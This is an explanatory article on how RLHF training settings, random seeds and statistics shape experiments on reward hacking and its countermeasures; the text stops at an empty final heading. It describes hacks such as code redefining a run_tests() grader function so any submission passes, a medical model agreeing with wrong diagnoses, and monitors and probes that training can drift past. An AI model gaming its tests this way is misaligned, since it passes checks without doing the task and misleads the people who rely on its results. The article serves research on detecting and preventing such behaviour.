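# How implementation details of RLHF training affect reward hacking results

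## What happens in an RLHF run, and what must a countermeasure result show?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own answers instead of on example answers to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the classic version into three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program such as a unit test or an answer checker. The two variants share most of their components, so the term "RLHF pipeline" can cover both.

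In either case the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so training can raise it through answers that do not do the task. This is reward hacking. Researchers have proposed many countermeasures, and they usually test one by training a model with it and another without it, then comparing how often each hacks. The meaning of that comparison depends on the configuration, which is all the other settings of the run, many of which look too minor to mention.

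### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy, the language model being trained, writes one or more answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, so each update used 256 rollouts.

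The policy writes token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a number, the logit z_k, for every token k in its vocabulary, and the sampler turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the **sampling temperature**. If the logits of two candidate tokens differ by 2, the more likely token is drawn 88% of the time at τ = 1, 98% at τ = 0.5, and 73% at τ = 2. The rest of the step depends on this draw because training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never generated. Entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, is the usual measure of how widely the probabilities spread, and it is zero when a single token holds all the probability. If training drives entropy close to zero, the rollouts to a prompt become near copies of one another, which is called entropy collapse.

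Next comes the score. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, code that compiles earns 0.5 and code that passes the unit tests earns another 3.0. These numbers are a choice of **reward scale**, and many pipelines rescale or shift the scores again before using them. The scale matters because the score competes with a second term in the objective, which Lambert writes in essentially this form:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

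Here x is a prompt, y a rollout, R(x, y) its score, and E the average over prompts and rollouts. π_θ is the policy with its current parameters θ, and π_ref is the **reference model**, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalized, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model and leaves it less room to increase reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

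The pipeline can't sum over all possible answers, so it estimates the KL divergence from the tokens it sampled. The three common formulas for this estimate (k1, k2 and k3) do not all change the policy in the same way. Lambert explains that implementations of PPO, the older of the two main algorithms, traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO, the newer one, normally has it as a separate term in the loss. Many RLVR pipelines omit the penalty.

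A raw score of 3.5 is hard to use on its own, because on an easy prompt it may be what nearly every rollout gets. The pipeline therefore converts scores into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout or token did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the behaviour more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the other rollouts to the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with scores r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

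A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s_r

where r̄ is the mean score of the group and s_r its standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts score 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token of a rollout gets that rollout's value. If all four had scored the same, the difference from the mean would be zero and the group would teach the policy nothing. Dividing by s_r is one form of **advantage normalization**. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, which changes how much weight each prompt carries.

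Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead trains a value network, also called the critic, to predict future reward. It gives each token its own advantage:

A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

In this formula, s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, a_t is the next token, and Q(s_t, a_t) is the expected reward after choosing that token. V(s_t) is the expected reward before the choice, which the value network estimates. The reward at this token is r_t, which is mostly zero until the last token, apart from the KL penalty. The factor γ discounts later reward, and language-model pipelines usually set it to 1. The simplest implementation replaces the first two terms on the right with the sum of all rewards still to come, while more elaborate ones blend prediction errors over several tokens. Either way, V is learned during the run, and **how the value network starts**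 affects the early updates. In the simple version, if its first predictions are higher than the scores rollouts get, even decent answers begin with negative advantages.

The last stage is the update itself. Let ρ_t be the probability of token a_t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. For each token PPO maximizes

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

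where clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for a small number ε. Consider a token with a positive advantage. The update raises its probability until the ratio passes 1 + ε, at which point the gradient becomes zero and the push stops. For a negative advantage the same thing happens below 1 − ε. GRPO uses the same clipped expression with its own advantages. According to Lambert, pipelines commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before they discard it and sample again.

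### Reward hacking and its countermeasures

None of these stages has access to the developers' intention. For example, the coding task of Wong and colleagues contains a deliberate loophole. The grader evaluates a solution by calling a function named run_tests(). If the submitted code defines its own function of that name, that definition overwrites the grader's, and a version that checks nothing lets any code pass. If one of the two rollouts that scored 3.5 in the example above solved the problem and the other replaced the test function, both have an advantage of +1, and GRPO reinforces them equally.

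A formal definition of reward hacking needs two reward functions. The proxy R is what training measures, and the true reward R_true is what the developers care about. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates a definition from earlier theoretical work, under which the pair is hackable if one policy has a lower average proxy reward but a higher average true reward than another. A pair can be hackable without hacking occurring in a given training run. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines hacking as it occurs in a run, as behaviour that maximizes the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective.

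In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of test answers that the automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% under GRPO, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The direction of both changes was the same for all five random seeds. The reward curve alone would have looked like a success. However, more than half of the answers that the checker accepted were already wrong before reinforcement learning began, so the policy did not have to discover the hack.

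It also matters whether a hacking rate counts runs or responses, because a countermeasure could easily look strong on one measure and weak on the other. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if its exploiting responses outnumber its correct ones, or if its correctness rate has dropped below half the untrained model's, and they report the percentage of ten runs that meet this test. In their medical chat task, the hack is to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, which the untrained model already does some of the time. For that task, they instead report the percentage of responses that hack.

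Most countermeasures belong to one of four kinds, and each acts on a particular stage of the step.

- **Penalties** subtract reward from rollouts that a monitor, such as a second language model, flags as hacks. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time a hack earns 0.8 on average, against roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt.
- **Filtering** removes the flagged rollouts, so that they contribute nothing to the update.
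- **Changed prompts** alter the instructions during training. In one experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) the training prompt openly describes the loophole, and hacking almost vanishes once the description is gone at test time.
- **Regularization** restricts how the policy may change, most often through the KL penalty.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists further defences, which repair the reward model itself by combining several reward models or by removing a known bias, such as a bias toward long answers. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes reduced exploration, which makes the policy less likely ever to sample an unintended behaviour. Reduced exploration and the KL penalty are both ordinary training settings used as countermeasures, so in these cases the method is hard to distinguish from the implementation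 details.

### The effect of a countermeasure at a configuration

Let c be a configuration: the model, data, algorithm, temperature, β, reward scale, number of steps and everything else that defines the run. Write h_without(c) for the hacking rate after training at c without the countermeasure and h_with(c) for the rate with it, both as averages over random seeds. The effect of the countermeasure at c is

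Δ(c) = h_without(c) − h_with(c)

A positive Δ means less hacking. Both terms have to use the same c, and Δ is known only for that c until someone measures it for another. A training detail can undermine such a finding in three ways.

**The baseline never hacks.** A hacking rate cannot fall below zero, so Δ(c) can never exceed h_without(c). If the untreated run does not hack, the countermeasure cannot show an improvement, and a paper that reports only the treated run can make a countermeasure that does nothing look perfect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study hacking. Qwen 3 models, chiefly the 8B and 14B sizes, were trained on it with single and multiple turns, different mixes of exploits and different hyperparameters. They learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look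 for hacks. In one run, some of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that passed because the tests were thin.

Yet all ten of Wong and colleagues' untreated runs hacked, on hard problems and with a smaller model from the same family. The two environments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Wong and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison within one environment. When they replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, so that the untrained model solved 49% of the dataset instead of 20%, only 60% of untreated runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. A countermeasure can therefore lower the share of runs that hack by at most 60 percentage points on the easier dataset and 100 on the harder one. A 70-step delay could also make a baseline that would later hack look clean if the run stopped early. Early stopping does not explain the lower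 rate here, since doubling the easier runs to 800 steps changed little.

The KL coefficient (β) may matter in a similar way. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO tended to hack mainly when β was small. However, it counts a short answer with little or no reasoning as hacking, which is a looser standard than requiring the model to replace a test function.

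The baseline can be fragile because a run may rarely or never sample the hack. A run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 102,400 rollouts. If the policy stayed fixed and hacked once in 10,000 rollouts, the hack would appear about ten times, and the update could reinforce it each time. If the policy hacked once in a million rollouts, about nine runs in ten would never sample the hack. A setting that changes the probability of rare answers can therefore move a run from one case to the other. This is an inference from the sampling process, not a measured hacking result.

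**The countermeasure changes a detail, and the detail does the work.** Suppose the baseline runs at c, but the treated run ends up at a slightly different configuration c′, perhaps with a larger β or a smaller effective batch. The difference that the paper reports then has two parts:

h_without(c) − h_with(c′) = ( h_without(c) − h_without(c′) ) + Δ(c′)

The part in brackets is the effect of the changed setting alone. It can account for the whole difference, and comparing only two runs cannot separate it from Δ(c′).

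Often the setting changes without anyone deciding to change it. In the earlier group that scored 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, subtracting a penalty of 3.0 from the rollout that hacked lowers its advantage from +1 to −0.58, as intended. But the penalty also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so the honest solution's advantage rises from +1 to +1.73, and that of the two failed attempts rises from −1 to −0.58. If the pipeline instead filters out the hack and normalizes the remaining three scores, the honest solution gets +1.41. In both cases, the countermeasure changes how strongly the policy learns the task, in addition to its effect on the hack. One useful control is a run with the same side effects but no information about hacking. Wong and colleagues come close to this with simulated monitors whose labels are wrong at random, including one that is no more accurate than chance. Hacking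 fell as the monitors' accuracy rose, which is some evidence that the information in the labels matters, not just the presence of penalties.

In a cruder version of the problem, the policy stops hacking because it has stopped learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares a new regularizer with a heavier KL penalty on a coding task whose test function the model can redefine. Without regularization, the hacking rate reached 49.8% under one of the prompts. Both remedies suppressed hacking, but the new regularizer kept most of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning, while the heavier KL penalty left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model under every prompt. Hacking rates alone would largely hide this difference, so a result must also include a measure of true task performance, and preferably a comparison with a model trained after the loophole has been closed.

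**The effect exists only near c.** Even a clean comparison, with a hacking baseline and a proper control, gives Δ at only one point. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that even the sign of an effect can depend on the algorithm. Sharing one policy across prompts switches from suppressing hacking to amplifying it when the paper's control parameter reaches 0.27 under GRPO, but 0.07 under plain gradient descent. Sharing a policy is not a countermeasure in the usual sense, but the definition of Δ does not rule out the same reversal for a countermeasure.

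Countermeasures should be tested at several configurations, with competing methods tuned equally carefully. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) partly does this. It compares a penalty on large gradients with a KL penalty, first choosing the best strength for each (β = 0.1 for the KL penalty) and then varying the learning rate for both. These sweeps cover one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on one instruction-following task, and the text describes their outcome as performance, not as a count of hacks. They provide better evidence about sensitivity to the learning rate than a single run would, but they don't show how the hacking rate would change with a different temperature, reference model or KL estimator.

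## How do we know that small choices can decide an RL comparison?

Much of the evidence that minor settings can decide a comparison between training methods comes from simulated robots, not language models. The policy in these experiments is a small neural network that takes in the state of a simulated body, chooses forces for its joints, and earns reward mostly for moving forward. Researchers used these tasks to rank algorithms, then found that the rankings depended on settings that few papers mentioned. All the experiments in this section, including the later ones on language models, measure reward or task performance, and none reports a rate of reward hacking, so any conclusion about hacking is an inference.

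### Simulated robots

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared four algorithms. One was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. TRPO picks each update to increase the expected advantage while holding the KL divergence between the old and the new policy below a fixed limit. (Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this limit applies to each update separately.)

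Henderson and colleagues trained agents with three public implementations of the RL algorithm TRPO, using the same hyperparameters and five random seeds for each. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average returns (total reward per attempt) were 1939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, where a single leg has to hop forward, the same three implementations averaged 2674, 1303 and 2828, so the one that did worst on HalfCheetah was narrowly the best on Hopper.

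The choice of TRPO program can also affect how clearly PPO appears to beat TRPO. At the same default settings, PPO scored 2201 on HalfCheetah. It led the first TRPO program by 262 points, less than the standard error of PPO's own average, but led the third by almost 2000. Either comparison would be honest, but a reader who knew only that the baseline was "TRPO" could not tell which program was used.

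The size of the network mattered about as much. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy's two hidden layers from 64 units each to 400 and 300, PPO's return on Hopper fell from 2790 to 61, while the first TRPO program improved slightly. They found that updates with the large network had on average 33.5 times the KL divergence of updates with the small one, and suggested that PPO would need a different learning rate or clipping range to compensate. So changing one setting can make another setting that worked well work badly. Henderson and colleagues recommended that papers report all hyperparameters and implementation details for both the baseline and the new method.

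One of their observations is close to reward hacking. On a swimming task, the policy can settle into curling up and flailing, which earns a return of about 130. The learning curve then looks like progress even though the policy never learns to swim, so they advised researchers to show the learned behaviour alongside the returns. They did not measure whether any setting made this outcome more common.

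Different programs give different results, but that doesn't show which part of the program is responsible. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the responsible part in the standard implementation of PPO. That implementation contained nine additions that the original PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all, including dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, clipping the value network's updates, lowering the learning rate over time and choosing the initial weights in a special way.

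Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations of these four choices, tuning the learning rate separately for each combination. Reward scaling, lowering the learning rate during training, and the initialization each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach the highest reward found in the search.

They then trained each algorithm with and without the additions, to separate the effect of the additions from that of the core algorithm. Each estimate used at least 80 agents. The average rewards were as follows.

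| Core algorithm | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with its additions and TRPO without them. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, PPO leads by 501 points. Without the additions, PPO scores 557 points lower, which puts it 56 points behind TRPO, so the additions account for more than the whole lead. On Hopper, they account for 371 points of PPO's 470-point lead.

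On Humanoid, PPO beats TRPO by 88 points without the additions and loses by 224 with them. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case, so settings that were supposed to be secondary determine which algorithm does better. However, TRPO got more tuning than PPO. Engstrom and colleagues searched over combinations of additions for TRPO and gave it a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO kept the standard set. Some of TRPO's advantage on Humanoid may come from that extra search. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are held fixed, which fits the Hopper results much better than the Humanoid results.

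The clipping step, usually presented as PPO's central idea, did less than expected. At the first gradient step on a batch, the policy has not yet changed, so every probability ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. A large step can move a ratio well outside the permitted range, where the zero gradient does not bring it back. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit.

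PPO without clipping but with tuned additions beat PPO with clipping and no additions on all three tasks. The unclipped version also used a policy learning rate five to eight times smaller than standard PPO's, so smaller steps may have partly substituted for clipping. That explanation is an inference from the published settings.

Testing sixteen combinations is manageable, but fifty two-way choices would give about 10¹⁵. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues built more than 50 choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five movement tasks for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). When they sampled every choice at random, the agents barely learned, because one bad value can ruin a run. They therefore divided the choices into eight groups, sampled at random within one group at a time, and kept everything else at a configuration known to work. They included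 the learning rate in every group because it interacts with so many other choices.

The study scored each choice mainly by the 95th percentile of the runs that used it, which is roughly the best performance to expect from 20 random configurations of the other choices in the group. This score is useful to someone who plans to tune those other choices. It is less informative about a paper that runs a single configuration, because a choice can matter a great deal at one setting and hardly at all after tuning.

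The most surprising result was that shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer improved performance on Humanoid by 66% on its own. With smaller weights, the policy's first actions hardly depended on its observations. Andrychowicz and colleagues noted that publications rarely mention this choice. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had found a form of it helpful on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that the results might differ because they had turned off value clipping. If so, whether normalization helps can depend on another implementation detail, even in the same environment.

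The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm. The details that matter may differ between implementations.

### Carrying the lesson to language models

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. They listed more than 20 implementation details, some of which they had to reconstruct from code or from the behaviour of the released model. For example, OpenAI's paper misstated the scale of the initial weights in the reward model's output layer, and they found the correct scale in the code. They had to make an educated guess about how OpenAI had reused its prompts over a million training episodes.

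Some of the details are bookkeeping that a paper on reward hacking would be unlikely to mention. Many pipelines use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to pad short answers to equal length. Training code ignores padding when it calculates the loss, so it also ignores the real end marker, and the model does not learn to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens for the end marker and the padding.

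They also disabled dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, two passes over the same answer give different probabilities, so PPO's ratio differs from 1 before any update and the KL estimate becomes unreliable.

A third detail is a fixed score of −1 for any answer without an end marker, a rule that they believe OpenAI applied. The reward model learned to score an answer only at its end marker, and its outputs at other tokens have no defined meaning. The rule gives every answer a defined score, but it also discourages long answers, so it is part of the proxy reward.

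These choices could distort a study of hacking. A model that never learned to stop would write long answers, and an experimenter looking for a policy that exploits a reward model that scores long answers higher could mistake the failure to stop for a hack. Huang and colleagues did not test this. They justify separate tokens and disabling dropout by explaining how the code works, without comparing runs with and without each detail. They did make that comparison for reward whitening, and found that it shortened the summaries.

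With the details in place, they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each. A GPT judge preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1B runs drifted unusually far from the starting model and earned higher reward, even after subtracting the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of the text ran words together without spaces. This is close to reward hacking as the term is used here, though the judge's preference is only a substitute for quality.

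A successful reproduction shows that a set of details works together, but not which of them would matter elsewhere. Findings on reward scaling, which PPO had needed in the robot experiments, still conflict. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with and without reward scaling. Training followed the same pattern in both cases, and they stated that this contradicted Engstrom and colleagues.

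The two experiments used different measures, however. Engstrom and colleagues compared final reward. Zheng and colleagues also tracked KL divergence, answer length and perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own text, because they had found reward to be a poor guide. Their policies learned patterns that exploited the reward model while human and GPT-4 evaluations did not improve. In their experiment, scaling did not stabilize training by these measures. They describe policies that exploit the reward model but do not count how often this happens, so we cannot tell from their result whether scaling changes the hacking rate.

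Another difference is that Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every combination, while Zheng and colleagues kept it fixed and ended many runs once they had seen enough to compare methods. The value network in the chat experiments also started as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions may already have been on about the right scale, leaving less for reward scaling to correct. Neither team tested this explanation, but it fits with what Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect, which is that the scale of value targets matters because it changes how fast the value network learns.

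Penalties, by contrast, helped more in the chat runs than in the robot runs. In the robot sweep, penalties and constraints on entropy or KL divergence gave no significant help on four of the five tasks. Of the methods Zheng and colleagues tried for restraining the policy in their chat runs, only a penalty on entropy or KL divergence gave lasting stability. The penalties were not identical, since the chat runs measured divergence from the starting model and the robot runs measured it from the previous policy or a standard normal distribution. Still, anyone who used the robot results to decide which details to report for a language model would have reported reward scaling and left out the KL penalty.

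### Tricks that help one model and hurt another

By 2025, researchers working on reasoning models had proposed many modifications of GRPO and PPO, and their advice often conflicted. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several of these modifications in a single codebase. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version (only pretrained) and an aligned version (trained further). They trained on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems, 5,000 of each, and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

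One disputed choice is how to average the loss. In a batch with one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900, the long answer gets 90% of the weight if every token counts equally, and 50% if every answer does. Equal weight per token worked better for the 8B base model, especially on hard problems, but equal weight per answer worked better for the aligned 8B model in most settings.

The same choice could plausibly affect hacking. A hack that skips the work may be much shorter than an honest solution, and token weighting would then give it a smaller share of the update. Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

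Raising the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, also affected aligned and base models differently. It slowed entropy collapse and improved accuracy in the aligned models, but in the base models it had little effect on entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Among the aligned models, the best limit was 0.32 for the 4B model and 0.28 for the 8B. Ignoring answers that the length limit cuts off helped considerably when the limit was 8,000 tokens and much less when it was 20,000.

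These results show that a detail can matter for one version of a language model but not for another, even when both are versions of the same model. The initial policy also had an unexpectedly large influence in the robot sweep. The evidence is limited because it covers only one model family, and the shaded bands on the learning curves show how much each curve oscillates, not how much seeds differ. Training also improved the aligned models by only about 2%, which makes it hard to tell a good trick from a mediocre one.

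Before training, Liu and colleagues removed many problems whose answer was "true" or "false", because a model can get these right with faulty reasoning. This makes accuracy a better measure of mathematical ability, but it also removes an easy way for the policy to earn reward without doing the task. The experiments were therefore less likely to reveal whether a trick encourages such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues cite an argument from work on another algorithm, REINFORCE++, that optimizing too heavily within a single prompt can cause reward hacking. Their experiments compare accuracy, so they cannot show whether that argument is right.

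## How different are two runs that differ only in their random seed?

A random seed is the number that initializes a program's random number generator. In an RLHF pipeline, the generator determines the order of the prompts and which tokens are sampled, so two runs with the same configuration but different seeds soon produce different rollouts and updates. If such runs often end with different hacking rates, a difference of similar size between a run with a countermeasure and a run without one is weak evidence that the countermeasure works.

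### Three seeds per condition

Wong and colleagues published a first version of their coding environment, with the same run_tests() loophole, in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, with the same batch size of 256 rollouts (16 per prompt), and ran each condition with three seeds.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every untreated run, the model found the loophole, typically after 80 to 100 steps. The trained models then hacked in about 79% of their responses to test problems, even though the function to overwrite now had a different name. In another 14%, they solved the problem and overwrote the function anyway.

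Wong and colleagues compared three countermeasures: a penalty, screening, and inoculation prompting. The penalty subtracted as much reward from a flagged rollout as a correct solution earns. Screening filtered out flagged rollouts. Both need a monitor to flag rollouts, and they tried five: the true labels, the true labels with random errors that reduced accuracy to 90% or 70%, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and a language model acting as judge. Inoculation prompting asks for the hack or presents it as acceptable during training, then drops that instruction at test time, in the hope that the model learns to hack only when asked.

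With the true labels, the penalty kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Results with imperfect monitors were less consistent. With the 90% accurate monitor, one of the three penalized runs hacked, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%. With the probe, no penalized run hacked but one screened run did. With the judge, two of the three screened runs hacked. Across all five monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 screened runs and one of the 15 penalized runs.

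Results from inoculation prompting varied a great deal between runs. Nearly all of these runs hacked during training, as intended. After the instruction was removed, some models rarely hacked, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented this instructed the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also reduced task performance the most.

### All-or-nothing outcomes

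Most of the penalized and screened runs either stayed clean or reached hacking rates of 40 to 60%. A feedback loop would explain this. At a rate of 0.09%, a hack or an attempted hack appears about once every four steps. A hack that succeeds on a problem the other rollouts fail gets a large positive advantage, so the policy hacks slightly more often and later updates have more hacks to reinforce. If a countermeasure weakens this loop without breaking it, a few rollouts sampled early in training may determine whether the run stays clean.

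This explanation is an inference from how GRPO works, but two of the failures fit it. In one screened run, the monitor removed more than half of the rollouts, and hacks dominated those that remained. In one penalized run, hacks still received a higher average reward than failed attempts. Wong and colleagues saw each kind of failure in only one or two runs.

When outcomes are all-or-nothing, the average may not describe any of the runs. If only one of the three runs behind the 15% average broke out, their hacking rates would be roughly 0%, 0% and 45%, and the countermeasure would have prevented hacking in two of them. A countermeasure that left all three runs at 15% would have the same average without preventing hacking in any of them. With only three runs, one more breakout at a hacking rate of about 50% would also raise the average by about 17 points.

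The usual error bars don't help much here. Hacking rates of 0%, 0% and 45% have a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 26 points, so the standard error of the mean is 15 points. An interval of two standard errors either side of the mean runs from −15% to 45%, but a hacking rate can't be negative. It is better to report the rate for every run and count how many runs began hacking.

### How many runs a comparison needs

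Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare such counts when they are small. Suppose all three baseline runs hack and none of the three runs with a countermeasure do. If the countermeasure had no effect, the same three runs would have hacked regardless of group, and they all ended up in the baseline group by chance. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six runs as the baseline, and only one produces this result. A two-sided test also counts the one that produces the opposite result, so p = 2/20 = 0.10.

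With n runs in each condition and a perfect split, the formula is

p = 2 / C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. For four runs each, this gives 2/70, or 0.029. The table also shows what happens if one treated run hacks. Its last column gives the highest true breakout rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no breakouts among the treated runs.

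| Runs per condition | p if all baseline runs and no treated runs hack | p if one treated run hacks | Highest plausible breakout rate after no breakouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 26% |

With three runs per condition, a comparison can't reach the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. With four, it can only if every run in one condition hacks the reward and none in the other does, and with five, it can still reach the threshold if one run breaks that pattern. Even ten runs without reward hacking are compatible with a countermeasure that fails a quarter of the time.

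A p of 0.10 does not mean the countermeasure failed. The test uses only the six runs in the comparison, and if many earlier runs at the same configuration had all shown hacking, three clean treated runs would be stronger evidence than the p-value suggests. But the evidence for the December result, that penalties prevent breakouts better than screening, is weak on its own. Four breakouts in 15 runs against one in 15 gives p = 0.33, if we ignore the differences between monitors.

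### Why more samples do not replace more runs

Wong and colleagues nevertheless reported several of the December differences as significant at the 1% level. To compare two conditions, they averaged 30 scores for each condition on each of 113 test problems, ten from each of its three trained models, and ran a paired t-test on the averages. A small p-value from this test is good evidence that the two sets of three models behave differently on problems like these, but it isn't evidence that three new training runs would show the same difference.

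To see why, suppose an experimenter trains R models and takes m responses from each. If we treat the responses as independent, the variance of the average hacking rate is approximately

σ²_run / R + σ²_response / (R · m)

The first term comes from differences between trained models, and the second from the randomness of individual responses. Suppose half of all runs stay at a hacking rate of zero and half reach 50%. With three runs and 1,130 responses from each, as in the December test, the first term gives a standard error of 14.4 points and the second gives 0.6 points. Taking ten times as many responses would reduce the second to 0.2 points but leave the first unchanged. Training three more models would reduce the first to 10.2 points.

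### What changed with ten seeds

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an intermediate version of the project, added the medical chat environment and listed variability across training runs as a challenge. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, added a third environment, in which the model writes short biographies and can earn reward by inventing facts. Wong and colleagues now used ten seeds per condition and doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps.

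The additional runs changed the results most for screening with the true labels. In December, the three runs averaged 0.9%, too low for any of them to have broken out. In the follow-up, four of ten runs broke out, even though screening had removed every response that met the definition of a hack. That definition covers only responses that overwrite the test function and fail the real tests. A correct solution that also overwrites the function stays in the batch, so the update can keep reinforcing overwriting.

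The three clean runs in December could have been luck. If screening fails 40% of the time, three runs will all stay clean 22% of the time. The longer runs also gave hacking more time to appear, and the reported counts do not separate these two explanations. Screening with the true labels still seems to help, but it doesn't reliably prevent hacking, which broke out in four of ten screened runs and all ten untreated runs (p = 0.011).

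Even ten seeds can leave a large effect uncertain. The number of hacking runs dropped from ten to six on the easier dataset, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.087 for that difference. Wong and colleagues did find the 70-step delay in onset significant at p < 0.001. Counting only whether each run hacked leaves out when the hacking began, so the evidence that easier problems hold back hacking is stronger than it appears from the run counts.

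In the follow-up, probes trained on examples of the hack itself continued to suppress it with more seeds. Wong and colleagues built one such probe from the outputs of their first three untreated runs, then used it to penalize hacking in new runs with the same three seeds and with seven others. The probe suppressed hacking in both groups, but with the seven new seeds the model's activations shifted so that the probe's score fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. There was no such shift with the original seeds. A countermeasure developed and tested on the same seeds may therefore look more robust than it is.

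Some failures are too rare to show up in three seeds. In 12 of the project's 670 training runs, the model stopped solving problems, and its responses became trivial code, blank space or garbled text. The risk was much higher in some conditions. Under the heaviest penalty, which grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended this way.

Wong and colleagues state in their conference abstract that better monitor designs reduced hacking rates across seeds from 70–100% to 0% in the medical and biography environments. In a later version, they limit the claim to some interventions and say that hacking fell to its level before training. The results support the more cautious wording. In the biography task, the best judge monitor lowered the hacking rate by 86 percentage points and fully suppressed the behaviour, but the best probe lowered it by only 9.

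One reader ran the released code without any countermeasure and reported almost no hacking. Another said that the environment worked, although some of the training responses in their test came from a model that already hacked. An unusual seed could explain the first report, but it isn't the most likely explanation, since all ten untreated runs in the follow-up hacked. A different dataset, software version or setting could also be responsible, and the first reader didn't give enough detail to tell.

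### When hacking takes over

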